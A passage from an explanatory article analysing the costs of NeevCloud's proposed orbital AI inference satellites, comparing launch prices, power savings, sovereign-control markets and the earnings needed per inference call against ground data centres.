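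Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google ask when launching solar power would cost about as much as buying power on the ground. At $200 per kilogram, the launch would cost $810 to $7,500 per kilowatt per year over a satellite's life, depending on the satellite's weight. American data centres spend $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt per year on power. NeevCloud's launches would cost at least $56,000 per kilowatt per year, even if each node lasted five years.

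Google's researchers expect launch prices to fall to $200 per kilogram by about 2035. SpaceX's prices have dropped by about 20 percent with each doubling of the total mass it has launched. Continuing that trend would take around 180 launches a year by Starship, SpaceX's giant reusable rocket. The researchers describe this as a feasible path, not a full economic analysis, and don't include the cost of building the satellites.

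Agnikul's prices could fall with experience too. If they dropped by 20 percent with each doubling of the number of launches, the 600th launch would cost between $450,000 and $1 million. All 600 would cost $0.4 billion to $0.9 billion, and the first network, including its hardware, would cost $1 billion to $1.5 billion. But Rocket Lab's Electron, first advertised at about $5 million, costs more now, after dozens of flights.

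*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* is more optimistic about launch costs. It compares a one-gigawatt data centre on the ground, which would cost $35 billion to $60 billion to build, with 8,000 satellites that would cost $2 billion to launch. The $2 billion figure assumes a launch price of $200 per kilogram and satellites that weigh 10 kg per kilowatt, a weight that comes from Elon Musk. At Falcon 9's current price and the 28 kg per kilowatt that NeevCloud's node weighs, the launches would cost $94 billion. The paper gives no cost for building the satellites.

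The paper's ground figure is still useful because it includes the servers. It works out at $35,000 to $60,000 per kilowatt, while NeevCloud's hardware would cost $80,000 per kilowatt before launch. The paper probably underestimates the price of servers. It puts them at $12 billion to $20 billion, but 8,000 of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks would cost at least $24 billion. Correcting that might raise the ground total to $70,000 per kilowatt, but NeevCloud's node would still be more expensive, even with a free launch.

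Starcloud's Philip Johnston has a commercial interest in orbital computing, but he also says that it generally costs more today than computing on the ground. He told McKinsey that it would become competitive at a launch price of around $500 per kilogram. His figures are consistent with one another. Starcloud's planned 200-kilowatt satellite would weigh about 3 tonnes, so launching it at that price would cost $7,500 per kilowatt. Johnston expects the rest of the infrastructure to cost under $5,000 per kilowatt, for a total of about $12,500, compared with $12,000 to $15,000 for American data centres. A satellite with as much mass per kilowatt as NeevCloud's would need a launch price of $250 to $360 per kilogram to match the American data centres.

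| | Mass per kW | Launch price per kg |
|---|---|---|
| Turyshev | 40 kg | $250 to $1,000 to compete, including the cost of building the satellite |
| Agüera y Arcas and colleagues | about 20 to 190 kg | $200 to compete with the cost of power |
| *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* | 10 kg | $200, assumed |
| Johnston, in McKinsey | 15 kg | about $500 to compete |
| NeevCloud's node on a small rocket | 28 kg | $10,000 to $23,000 |

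*The Cost and Network Limits* finds that training a large model in orbit would cost at least 100 times as much as on the ground, but this result doesn't apply to NeevCloud, which plans only inference. The paper finds inference promising if each request stays on one satellite, as it could with NeevCloud's small models.

Turyshev's cost rule applies to satellites of any size, but small ones usually do worse under it because each of the 600 nodes needs its own radio, flight computer and pointing system. Most of the studies also assume orbits with almost constant sunlight, while NeevCloud's nodes might sit idle for more than a third of each orbit.

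The forecasts of cheap launches don't apply to Agnibaan, because they depend on very large rockets that fly often. If Starship reached $200 per kilogram, SpaceX could launch a 350 kg satellite for $70,000. NeevCloud would then have little financial reason to buy a whole small rocket for each node.

### Free sunlight and shared hardware

Skyroot's co-founder Pawan Chandana told Outlook Business that "the lowest cost of compute will be in space", because solar panels could produce up to eight times as much energy there as on Earth. Ravichandran told Prasath that cooling is a large part of a ground data centre's running costs.

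Both advantages are real, but they save little money. A node that draws 12.5 kilowatts in sunlight would use about 67,000 kilowatt-hours a year. At ₹8 per kilowatt-hour, a typical price for an Indian business, the same electricity on the ground would cost about $5,600, or $8,400 with a generous allowance for cooling. Over five years, running the node in orbit would save $42,000, about 1 percent of the price of the cheapest small-rocket launch.

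Ravichandran's other argument is better. He says that sharing hardware between the rocket and the satellite makes the system more cost-efficient. The Week goes further, saying the plan "significantly slashes capital expenditure and deployment costs". An ordinary satellite body of this size can cost several million dollars when a company orders only one or two. But to save that money, NeevCloud has to buy a whole rocket for each node, which usually costs more per satellite than sharing one. Ravichandran told IIT Madras that Agnikul wants to offer satellites a personal cab instead of a public bus.

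Launching each node on its own small rocket would cost $1 million to $6.8 million more than launching it on a Falcon 9. Using the rocket stage as the satellite's body saves money only if it cuts the cost of the satellite by more than that. It might for the first few nodes, but a factory making 600 ordinary satellite bodies could make each one much more cheaply. The converted stage would also still need its own panels, batteries, radiators and controls. If the companies can make all of those for $650,000, a frame to hold them shouldn't cost millions.

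### Selling coverage and control

NeevCloud doesn't have to offer the cheapest computing if its customers want something that an ordinary data centre can't provide. For example, a navy might pay well for AI that it can use at sea and that no other country can switch off.

In 2024 the Indian government approved about ₹27,000 crore ($2.8 billion) for 52 surveillance satellites of its own, slightly more than the lower estimate for NeevCloud's first 600 nodes. In November 2026 its Technology Development Board agreed to give Astrome Technologies of Bengaluru ₹64 crore ($6.7 million) to develop AI-enabled satellites for electronic intelligence, according to IANS's *Govt signs Rs 64 crore deal with Astrome for AI-enabled intelligence satellite* (2026). That would pay for only one NeevCloud node and its launch, with some money left over.

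Surveillance satellites are easier to justify than an orbital computing network because they collect information that India can't gather from the ground, while most of the network's computing could be done there. If the cost of replacing NeevCloud's nodes were split among 10,000 ships, border posts and other remote sites, it would come to $54,000 to $180,000 a year for each. That might be acceptable for a warship, but a border camera could use an on-site chip that costs less than $700.

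Marketing the network as Indian-controlled also limits the number of customers, because other governments may be as reluctant to depend on India as India is to depend on them. Yet a node at 400 km can't stay over one country. It would be within range of some part of India only about 2 percent of the time, or perhaps twice that in an orbit chosen for the purpose. If nearly all the customers were in India, they would have to pay for a worldwide network whose satellites were out of range most of the time.

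### What each call would have to earn

At the claimed 10 million calls a day, a node would handle 18 billion calls in five years. If it cost $4.5 million including launch, each call would have to earn:

4,500,000 / (10,000,000 × 365 × 5) ≈ $0.00025

| Cost per million calls | Node lasts five years | Node lasts three years |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware only | $55 | $91 |
| With a $3.5 million launch | $247 | $411 |
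| With an $8 million launch | $493 | $822 |

Small models can be run far more cheaply on the ground. In 2025 the American company Groq charged 5 cents per million tokens read and 8 cents per million written for Llama 3.1 8B, a model that would fit on one of NeevCloud's chips. At those prices, a million calls with 100 tokens each way would have cost $13. NeevCloud would have to charge 19 to 63 times as much to recover the cost of its nodes and launches, and 4 to 7 times as much even if launches were free.

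That assumes every node is busy all day. If the nodes were busy only about 35 percent of the time, as in Guo and colleagues' simulation of nearest-satellite routing, NeevCloud would need to earn $710 to $2,400 per million calls. If it sold only to customers in India and its nodes were useful 2 percent of the time, it would need $12,000 to $41,000 per million calls.

Analysing pictures could earn more per call. Amazon's image-recognition service charged about $1,000 per million pictures in 2025, a price that would cover the cost of a fully used node. But anyone with a suitable chip can run a similar model for much less. Sending a node 10 million half-megabyte pictures a day would also require a continuous uplink of about 460 megabits a second.

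Other satellites might be better customers. Johnston told McKinsey that Starcloud would mostly serve other spacecraft in the near term, at significantly higher prices than on the ground. NeevCloud would have to earn $13 to $45 per kilowatt-hour of computing, even if its nodes ran through every sunlit minute. On the ground, an H100 rented for around $2 to $3 an hour in 2025, and it uses about a kilowatt, including its share of the server and cooling. Satellite operators would therefore have to pay roughly 5 to 20 times as much.
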